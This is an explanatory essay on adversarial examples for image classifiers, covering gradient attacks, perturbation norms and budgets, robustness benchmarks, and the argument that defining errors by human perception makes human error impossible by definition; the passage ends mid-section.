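# Human Perception as the Implicit Standard for Adversarial Examples

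## Adversarial examples and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by small amounts. The photograph looks the same to a person, but a classifier that had labeled it correctly now labels it incorrectly, often with high confidence. Similar attacks work against malware detectors, but most of the research concerns images. Under the usual definition, a change is small if people do not notice it, so any claim that people are more robust than machines depends on using human perception as the standard.

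### From pixel values to a wrong label

To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function from such lists to labels. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", writes this function as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of values in the picture and k is the number of labels. Most test pictures come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, so m is 3,072. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs, which networks commonly take in at 224 by 224 pixels, so m is 150,528. A third dataset, MNIST, consists of greyscale handwritten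 digits.

Training determines the function a neural network computes by adjusting the network's many weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. These adjustments rely on the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and change the pixels to increase the loss. To get one particular wrong label, the attacker changes the pixels to lower the loss for that label.

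Szegedy and colleagues posed this as a search for the smallest change r that turns picture x into a member of a chosen wrong class l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

They could solve this only approximately, but for every sample and every network they studied, they found an altered picture that the network got wrong but that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set of assorted photographs, the network classified every altered picture as an ostrich. They also compared the attack with random noise on MNIST. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable for people, yet the network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. So the direction of a change matters far more to these networks than its size.

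The result was surprising because of the assumption that a change people cannot see does not change an image's category. The 2013 paper calls the perturbations "imperceptible" and says a good network should withstand them because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the earlier ImageNet examples as "indistinguishable to the human eye".

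The 2014 paper also offered an explanation, which starts from a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n values and the weights have average magnitude m (now a weight, no longer a count of pixels). If the attacker moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn. No single value has moved by more than ε, but the total effect rises in proportion to n. With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.01 per value, the output moves by about 15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and they turned it into an attack that needs only one gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method:

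η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. The perturbation η therefore moves every input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

The most famous adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3%, though the two look identical. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the picture with the same figures. Goodfellow and colleagues set the size of the change, ε, at .007 on the network's internal scale and equated that with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) puts it just below one step of the 8-bit scale,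 which means that an ordinary 8-bit PNG file could not store the change. Most of the adversarial changes that researchers now use in testing are considerably larger.

### The size of a perturbation

To compare attacks, researchers need a number for how much a picture has changed. Nearly all of them take it from the family of Lp norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out in the form that later work follows. For a perturbation v with entries v₁ to vₙ,

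‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The L2 norm is the case p = 2, the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. As p grows the largest entry dominates, and in the limit the L-infinity norm is simply the largest change to any one value. The L0 norm counts how many pixels have changed at all and ignores by how much. The three can disagree badly about which of two changes is bigger, as a CIFAR-10 image shows:

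| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 pixels | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 pixel | 1.73 | 1 |

A faint shift over the whole picture and a single glaring dot have almost the same size in L2. The dot is about 32 times larger in L-infinity, while the faint shift is a thousand times larger in L0.

If a perturbation changes each of an image's d values by ε, its L2 size is ε√d, the largest possible for an L-infinity size of ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.7. The same change to a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, gives about 12.2. An L2 size therefore means little without the image's dimensions. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 size of 0.5 is only about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly, but an attacker could instead change a single value by half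 its range.

Most current work uses L-infinity. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defended the choice with a comparison on MNIST. With the 1s excluded, since many look like 7s, the closest two images of different digits under L2 were a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which left a 4 recognisable as a 4, had an L2 size of 4.8. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a 4 to be changed into a 9. Under L-infinity, the noise measures only 0.3, while the nearest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow's explanation is that an L-infinity limit stops the attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels to draw or erase a stroke. The comparison covers only digits, and Goodfellow considers the norm relevant mainly to visual recognition. Carlini and Wagner did not choose between the norms and conceded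 that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity".

### Budgets, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Fixing a norm and a largest permitted size gives a perturbation budget, written ε. Under L-infinity, the attacker may do anything to the picture that moves no value by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both attack and defence around the worst case inside that budget:

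min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The formula works from the inside out. For a picture x with label y, the attacker picks the permitted perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L. E averages this maximum loss over the data, and the defender picks the weights θ that minimize that average. The formula uses the original picture's label y for x + δ too, which assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label. Mądry and colleagues wrote that they choose the permitted set to capture "perceptual similarity" and left better notions of it to future research.

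Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner step. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves any value that exceeds ε back to the limit, and repeats. Training a network on the resulting pictures is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version that took less computation in 2014, training an MNIST network on ordinary pictures and one-step attacks with equal weight. This cut the network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets one-step training gives no protection against PGD, which is why the repeated version replaced it.

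The resulting score, robust accuracy, is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is NP-hard, and so impractical at scale, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the pictures the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might break more of them. The estimate can vary widely with the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. To reduce this variation, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break.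 It also records any lower figure that another attack achieves.

Adversarially trained networks have much higher robust accuracy than ordinary ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The most robust models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took from RobustBench reach 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Bunzel also found that robust models have lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

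### Where the customary limits come from

All of these scores depend on ε. For L-infinity attacks, the usual values are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. RobustBench also has an L2 track for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still trains, ranks and attacks its ImageNet models at 4/255.

The origin of these perturbation limits is hard to trace. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and gave no reason for that value in the body of the paper. Croce and colleagues took their limits from the existing literature, and added that the choice should keep the true label the same for every image in the permitted set. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 as "similar to all previous works", but lowers it to 3/255 for a set of grey tissue images. The limits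 look much more like an inherited convention than a result of measuring human perception.

An attack can break an ordinary network with a budget smaller than 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack's success rate against a CIFAR-10 network is 100% at both 8/255 and 4/255, 94% at 2/255, and 56% at 1/255. The 8/255 budget mainly makes the test harder for networks with a defence.

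One early justification for limiting perturbation size was based on image precision rather than human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014 that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences. Applied strictly, this argument would reduce the CIFAR-10 budget to less than an eighth of its present size. For MNIST, the same paper used ε = .25, far above any such threshold, and justified it on the grounds that people can still read the digits easily.

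A budget such as 8/255 can stand in for "a person would not notice the change" or for "a person would give the same label", and the number alone does not show which condition it enforces. *SORA* invokes both in one sentence. The first is normally stricter, since someone who sees no difference has no reason to change the label, but someone who sees speckle over a cat can still recognise the cat. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) sets separate limits for the two on CIFAR-10, judging from sample images. Above 16/255 the change becomes visible, and above 30/255 a person no longer recognises the class. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately used 32/255 on ImageNet photographs, which was enough for their subjects to notice on the screen but, in their judgement, too little to change the class for a viewer with unlimited time. In 2018, Goodfellow wanted only the second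 condition, with ε as large as the classes allow, and called the aim of keeping perturbations imperceptible "a common misconception".

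## Three ways human judgement enters the definition

A budget depends on what people see, whether it stands for "nobody would notice" or "everybody would give the same label". Human judgement also enters earlier, because people usually supply the correct labels. Researchers can rely on people for up to three jobs: saying what the original input shows, confirming that the change is invisible, and confirming that the altered input still means the same thing. With the panda photograph, a person can do all three by looking at the two pictures once, which makes the jobs easy to confuse, but in other cases they are separate.

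### Labels, visibility and meaning

Some tasks need no human labels. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) describes an attack on software that detects malicious PDF files. The attacker modifies a harmful file until a trained classifier labels it safe. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, opens the file and determines the correct label by whether the file does damage. It also checks whether the modified file still does what the original did. Whether a person could tell the two files apart does not matter. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) also uses malware as its example of a task with a known answer, and points out that the labels in image datasets record what people perceived "rather than some verified ground truth".

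A change can also be easy to see without altering the meaning. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reproduces an image of a stop sign with stickers that a recognition system classified as a yield sign. Buckner also describes patterned glasses that led face recognition software to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Anyone can see the stickers and the glasses, but no driver would take the sign to mean "yield". *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also uses traffic signs to argue that "there is no point in assuming imperceptibility", since a car has to classify the sign correctly whether or not the change is visible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes attacks as changes that people do not regard as relevant, and notes that some leave clearly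 visible patterns in uniform areas of a picture.

Finally, a human label for the original does not guarantee that the altered version keeps its meaning. One attack that Henderson and colleagues examined added the words "cram" and "cheesy" to a sentence that ranked a film among an actor's best screen work, and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. Henderson and colleagues doubt that this was a mistake, because the two words may have changed what the sentence means. They also cite a survey on altered reading passages in which people sometimes changed their answers too. Image benchmarks have the same problem, because a person labels the original photograph but usually nobody looks at the altered one. Goodfellow explained in 2018 that labelling every attack image by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the nearby original. The norm limit is meant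 to keep the change small enough that the copied label is still correct.

Visibility is also a matter of degree. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that process images and text, reports a test in which people sorted 50 pictures, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at an L-infinity limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and 27.4% at a limit of 8. At 8 they also made more mistakes on the clean pictures, so some of the flags were probably guesses. In a second test, ten people each saw 40 pictures, all altered at the limit of 16, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from another. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures only rank the attacks. Still, they show that changes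 made under the same limit can differ greatly in visibility.

### The circular argument

Here, h(x) is the label that people give to an input x, and x′ is the altered version of x. Each of the three uses of human judgement corresponds to a premise.

- **The label premise.** The correct label of any input is the one people give it, so an error is a departure from h.
- **The invisibility premise.** x′ counts as an adversarial example only if people cannot tell it from x.
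- **The meaning premise.** x′ counts only if people judge that it still shows what x showed, so that h(x′) = h(x).

Suppose x′ fools people, which means they label it incorrectly. But under the label premise, the correct label of x′ is h(x′), the label people give it. They therefore cannot be wrong about x′ or any other input, altered or not.

Either of the other two premises also rules out human error, given the usual convention that x′ keeps the correct label of x. People who see no difference between x and x′ have no reason to answer differently, so if they were right about x, they are right about x′. The meaning premise admits only inputs on which people's answer has not changed. A definition therefore allows human error only if it drops all three premises, or if the people who set the standard are not the people being tested.

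*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial perturbations for a classifier f relative to a base classifier g, which in vision tasks is the human visual system. A perturbation from x to x′ is adversarial for f only if g gives x and x′ the same label, and f agrees with that label on x but not on x′. If people take the place of f as well, these conditions contradict each other, because g(x′) must both equal g(x) and differ from it. Suggala and colleagues proposed the definition to stop penalising classifiers for following real changes of label.

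Elsayed and colleagues wanted to find out whether adversarial examples can fool people, but some definitions would have ruled that out before the experiment began. They objected to defining a mistake as any departure from the answer people give, because people could then never be mistaken. They also objected to requiring that adversarial examples be imperceptible, because a person who classifies a picture differently must perceive it differently.

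The second objection, from Elsayed and colleagues, holds only if a change counts as perceptible whenever it reliably shifts people's answers. Human perception is partly random, and *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) gives this as one reason why the usual attack methods do not work on people. Someone might call x a cat and x′ a dog by chance, without seeing any difference, but the same could happen if they saw x twice. Suppose instead that people answered "dog" reliably more often for x′ than for x, although nobody could see a difference when comparing the two. The change would then be perceptible by that standard, but imperceptible if the word means that people cannot report it.

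Published definitions differ in which premises they use. Henderson and colleagues quote eleven, mostly from work on text, and four of these mention imperceptibility or human perception. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) is especially explicit, requiring that a human cannot visually distinguish x′ from x and that the classifier gets x′ wrong. Wichmann and Geirhos use a norm-based definition, which mentions only the original's label and the size of the change. The table marks the premises behind some common definitions. "Through the data" means that the definition takes the labels as given, although people usually supplied them in image tasks.

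| Definition | People set the correct label | Change must be invisible | People must find the meaning unchanged | Room for human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Through the data | Yes | Assumed, because the change is small | None |
| *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* | Through the data | Yes | Not a separate condition | None |
| *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* | Not specified | No | Yes | None |
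| Suggala and colleagues | Yes, in vision tasks | No, only a norm limit | Yes | None |
| Elsayed and colleagues, working rule | Yes, for the original | No | Yes, for viewers with unlimited time | For viewers with limited time |
| Wichmann and Geirhos | Through the data, for the original | No, only a norm limit | No | Yes |
| Goodfellow, preferred definition | Only as an approximation | No | No | Yes |

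### Goodfellow's absolute standard

In 2018, Goodfellow preferred a definition from a blog post he had written with colleagues the year before, in which an adversarial example is an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The change need not be small or hidden, and the input need not be altered from an original. Goodfellow counts a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to confuse a vision model, which tagged it only as "material". His family could tell that it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. An input still counts if the attack fails, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

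On this view, a mistake is a deviation from "some absolute standard of correct behavior". In object recognition, human labellers may be the best available approximation to that standard, but they are subject to mistakes and illusions. Goodfellow hopes for systems that are harder to fool than people. That would be impossible if human labels defined correctness, since no system could be more correct than the labellers. Read literally, the definition covers only inputs to machine-learning models, but Elsayed and colleagues extend it to human subjects without difficulty.

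The reply works well when the right answer does not depend on people. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. A person in a hurry may well call 91 prime, because it is odd, does not end in 5, and is missing from the multiplication tables most people learn, but it is 7 × 13. Someone who wanted to fool people could show them 91, 221 and 323, which are all products of two primes and would remain so even if most people called them prime.

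Elsayed and colleagues call it philosophically difficult to define the true class of an altered photograph. An ordinary photograph of a cat shows a cat that was in front of the camera, but once someone has changed the pixels, they concede, the image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene. (The published version replaces "real" with "non-contrived", a sensible correction, since anyone could print the altered image and photograph the print.) For their experiment they relied on human labels, counting an altered image as misclassified if the answer differed from the label people gave the clean original. They assume that their small changes do not alter the true class.

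A definition could keep the original image's label as the correct one, but it would then need a limit on how much the image can change. The obvious way to set that limit is to ask people when the image stops looking like the original object. Without a limit, the rule does not depend on human perception. An altered photograph of a cat is still correctly labelled "cat", and people who see something else in it are wrong. But the rule gives absurd results when the change is large. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that an attacker who is allowed a large enough change can replace a picture of bananas with a picture of a crocodile, and the rule would still label the result "bananas".

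Goodfellow's definition avoids circularity in the concept of an error, but it changes little about how errors are measured in vision. A researcher who treats human labels as the truth and one who treats them as the best approximation will usually score the same pictures in the same way. They disagree about whether a confident human majority could be wrong, and for altered photographs neither has an independent way to find out. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited viewing time will first need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

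### Swapping the standard

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on whose labels are the standard. If two image classifiers disagree on 120 of 1,000 pictures, the one chosen as the standard scores 100% and the other scores 88%. Choosing the other one instead swaps the scores, though neither classifier has changed.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, also describe adversarial examples as inputs on which a model disagrees with "an oracle that defines the true label". They add that when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, however one defines correctness. Both are wrong if, for example, one reads a handwritten 3 as a 5 and the other reads it as a 7.

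An attacker now starts from pictures on which A and B agree, and can alter each one only slightly. The attacker finds 900 altered pictures that change A's label but not B's, and only 40 that change B's label but not A's. If B is the standard, A makes 940 errors, wrongly changing its label 900 times and wrongly keeping it 40 times. If A is the standard, the same 940 pictures count as errors by B, which wrongly keeps its label on 900 and wrongly changes it on 40.

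Whichever classifier is the standard, A's label changed 900 times under small perturbations and B's changed 40 times. If people replace B, they make no errors by definition, because they are the standard. But the finding that their answers changed less often than the machine's under changes of a given size is a measured result, and it could have been the opposite.

An experiment from November 2026 comes close to this set-up, with people as the outside judge. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used 1,008 images, each generated so that two of four adversarially trained classifiers would confidently disagree about it. Sixty people chose between the two competing labels, with no time limit. On the images made with a given classifier, that classifier's label matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of individual choices. The scores had to average 50%, because every choice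 agrees with exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. A less constrained comparison used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. They matched participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

### Two lights that look alike

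Colour vision provides a physical case in which people miss a difference that an instrument detects. The eye has three types of cone cell for colour. Each type responds to a weighted sum of the light across all wavelengths:

response of cone type i = ∫ S(λ) cᵢ(λ) dλ.

Here S(λ) is the intensity of the light at wavelength λ, and cᵢ(λ) is the sensitivity of that type of cone. If two lights produce the same three sums, they look the same under the same viewing conditions, however different their spectra are. For example, a yellow made from a single band of wavelengths can match a yellow mixed from red and green light. A spectrometer distinguishes the two because it measures the intensity at each wavelength.

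Suppose the task is to say whether a yellow light is pure or mixed, and a spectrometer sets the standard. An attacker can fool people by swapping a pure yellow lamp for a mixed one that looks the same. The physical change is large and the correct label changes, but people give the same answer as before. The assumption that an invisible change cannot alter the right answer fails here, because it is safe only when the right answer depends on what people can see. If the task is instead to name the colour as people see it, both lights are yellow, and an instrument that gave them different colour names would be wrong about at least one. The right standard depends on the purpose of the task. For example, someone matching a display to a paint sample needs the human standard, while a chemist identifying a gas from its glow needs the spectrometer.

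Photographs may also contain useful information that people cannot see. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates pets from wild animals using traces the camera leaves in the image. These traces could be invisible and still predict the label, because owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Buckner asks whether adversarial examples expose something similar, drawing on Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural images well. They concluded that the networks use patterns that predict the labels but that people cannot make out, and they describe the usual notion of robustness as "human-specified". Buckner leaves open whether such patterns are real properties of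 the objects or artefacts like lens flare.

The networks' answers are still wrong. A pattern may predict gibbons in untouched photographs, much as a camera trace may predict pets, but the attacker has added it to a photograph of a panda. The network has responded to a pattern that is really in the pixels and misidentified the animal. When the change is as small as the one in the panda picture, nobody seriously disputes that the correct label is the animal that was photographed.

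### Where human error remains possible

The definition is fully circular only when the same people, under the same conditions, both set the standard and are tested against it. Usually the standard is the majority's answer, and individuals sometimes disagree with it. In the 2026 experiment with disagreeing classifiers, the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. If that majority is the standard, participants were wrong on about one picture in seven on average.

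Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, went further and targeted particular people. They generated digit-like images near the boundaries between a network's classes and collected answers from 246 participants on 19,943 of them. People's answers varied substantially on more than half of the images. Wei and colleagues then tuned a network to each participant's answers, which improved its predictions for 241 of the 246. They used pairs of these networks to make new images meant to split two chosen people, and these images split the pair more often than a random baseline did. If either person is the standard, the image is an input designed to make the other one err. But no writer intended a particular digit in these images, so the only right answer is the one most people give, and a person can be wrong only by disagreeing with the majority.

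The same person can also misjudge a picture at a glance and get it right on a longer look. Elsayed and colleagues relied on this when they showed people altered pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and judged their answers against a label that viewers with unlimited time would generally accept. The standard was still human judgement, but with more time to look. The experiment could not extend to people who already have unlimited time, because no other viewers are better placed to judge their answers.

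A definition by norm applies to people and networks alike because it doesn't depend on what people can see. Wichmann and Geirhos start from an image i that a viewer correctly labels l. An altered image i + δ is adversarial if ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and the viewer no longer answers l. With an L-infinity limit of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 2.5/255), they made a standard network label a picture of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. They conjecture that no change of that size would make a person see a crocodile. They would be proved wrong if a person chose "crocodile" over "banana" in a forced choice, with the picture in the centre of vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. They think finding such a change is exceedingly unlikely, but say that "strictly speaking the answer is unknown".

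Wichmann and Geirhos also say that hard pictures, ambiguous pictures and visual illusions do not count as adversarial examples for people, even though people get them wrong. This is partly because the known cases are special images, whereas an attacker can alter almost any picture to fool an ordinary network. That difference is important, but relying on it makes the test for people stricter than the formula. A single banana picture that reliably looked like a crocodile after a tiny change would satisfy the formula without showing that people have the general weakness that networks have.

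The norm definition has its own drawback, because it keeps the original label even if the picture has really changed. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that a definition which only compares a classifier's answers before and after the change finds true errors only if nearby inputs share the same correct label, which is not true in general. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), attacks within the customary 8/255 limit "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. Under the norm definition, a person who gives such a picture its new label has made an error, even though the answer is correct under the label premise.

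## Formal definitions and the source of correct labels

Whether that person has made an error depends on which label the answer has to match. The same question arises for classifiers, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, sets out three answers that researchers use. Let h(x) be the classifier's label for an input x (h no longer stands for people), and let c(x) be the correct label. An attacker replaces x with a nearby x′.

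| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Correct label needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Neither input |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The original |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The altered input |

Researchers call the source of correct labels the oracle. In image tasks, it is usually a group of people. The prediction-change definition does not need an oracle, since it only compares two of the classifier's predictions. The corrupted-instance definition needs a correct label for the original input, which the dataset already contains. The error-region definition needs a correct label for the altered input, which usually nobody has labelled.

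All three definitions remain in use. Benchmarks follow the corrupted-instance definition when they compute robust accuracy, because they require the classifier to give the original picture's label for every perturbation within the budget. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same definition, while *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) has a separate measure of robustness for each definition.

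### Three moves on a line

The differences are easiest to see when the inputs are single numbers. Suppose the correct label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, but a classifier outputs "positive" only above 0.2. Its error region is the interval between 0 and 0.2, where it mislabels every input.

| Move | Classifier's answer | Correct label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
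|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.15 | positive, then negative | positive both times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 to −0.05 | positive, then negative | positive, then negative | Yes | Yes | No |
| −0.05 to 0.05 | negative both times | negative, then positive | No | No | Yes |

The move from 0.25 to 0.15 resembles the panda picture. It crosses the classifier's boundary but not the true one, so the classifier's label changes from right to wrong, and every definition counts the result as an adversarial example.

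The move from 0.25 to −0.05 crosses both boundaries, and the classifier is right before and after. The prediction-change definition still counts the move as adversarial because the classifier's answer changed. The corrupted-instance definition also counts it, because the new answer, "negative", differs from the label that was correct at 0.25. The error-region definition doesn't count it, because it alone uses the label that is correct at −0.05, which matches the classifier's answer.

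The move from −0.05 to 0.05 crosses only the true boundary, so the classifier should have changed its answer but did not. The other two definitions do not count this error, because the classifier's answer still matches both its earlier answer and the original input's correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call this an invariance adversarial example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

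For the same classifier and attack budget, the choice of definition also changes the attacker's overall success rate. If inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the classifier misclassifies 10% of them before any attack. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.1 then succeeds on 10% of inputs under prediction change, 15% under the corrupted-instance definition and 20% under the error-region definition.

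### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions that together make the definitions coincide. Initial correctness means that the classifier labels the original input correctly, so h(x) = c(x). Truth proximity means that a small change to the input does not change the correct label, so c(x) = c(x′). If both hold, h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so comparing h(x′) with any of them gives the same result.

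Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) write in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice, because classifiers are accurate and perturbations are small. That is fair for the panda. But initial correctness fails whenever a classifier gets the clean picture wrong, as the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did for 12.7% of clean pictures. Truth proximity also becomes a less safe assumption as the perturbation budget grows.

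Diochnos and colleagues show that the definitions can give very different measures of robustness, using rules that answer "yes" only if every item on a list is true. Suppose that a form is valid if four particular boxes are ticked, but a classifier accepts it only if those four and 96 others are ticked. On a random form, each box has an even chance of being ticked. Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker has to change the classifier's answer, which usually means ticking all the empty boxes among the 100, about 50 on average. Under the error-region definition, the attacker has to make the classifier wrong, which only takes ticking the empty boxes among the four that matter, about two on average, because the form is then valid and the classifier still rejects it. The corrupted-instance definition gives an average of about 47 changes.

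For this reason, Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default. They accept that the other two definitions can approximate it when nobody knows the correct label of x′, but they want to keep the definition of an error separate from the method of estimating it.

The corrupted-instance definition is the right one for tasks where the label describes something outside the picture. Diochnos and colleagues describe its goal as finding the true label of the original when the classifier has only a corrupted version. Suppose an attacker edits a scan of a patient with a tumour until it looks healthy. The patient still has the tumour, so "healthy" is the wrong answer, whether it comes from a classifier or a radiologist. The definition applies even when people are fooled, because it assumes nothing about what they notice. A handwritten 3 that someone has redrawn as a 5 is different.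 Its label doesn't describe anything outside the picture, so it is hard to say in what sense the picture is "really" still a 3.

### A perfect classifier

If the classifier's boundary is moved to 0, the classifier always agrees with the correct label, so no attack can succeed under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues assign such a classifier zero risk and infinite robustness. Under the other two definitions, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 still succeeds on 10% of inputs, for example by moving 0.05 to −0.05, even though the classifier labels both points correctly.

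People are in the same position whenever their own answers are the correct labels, so the error-region definition is circular again. The other two definitions avoid this but, like the norm definition, they count some correct answers as errors.

The choice of definition also affects what a theorem about adversarial examples means. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review several proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. Some use the error-region definition and apply only to classifiers that already make errors. A result by Shafahi and colleagues uses prediction change and covers perfect classifiers too. It concerns inputs whose n values all lie between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of that space. An input from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

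1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If three classes each fill a third of the space evenly, U is 3, and at ε = 1 the probability is about 98%. For a picture of CIFAR-10 size, that distance is about 4.6/255 per value if spread evenly. A perfect classifier would indeed change its answer after nearly all these attacks, but each new answer would be correct, since its boundary is the true one. The theorem shows that classes can lie very close together. It does not show that every classifier makes mistakes.

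Real images probably don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which makes U grow so fast that the bound can become uninformative. In their experiments, attacks still got easier at higher resolution, for reasons they leave open.

### Definitions that name the oracle

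Most early papers searched for a small change that altered the classifier's answer, and left the human observer out of the formula. Wang and colleagues objected to this in 2016 and added the oracle explicitly, as a "decision process generating ground truth labels for a task of interest". With f₁ for the classifier and f₂ for the oracle, x′ is an adversarial example for x if

f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′), d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂, and f₂(x) = f₂(x′).

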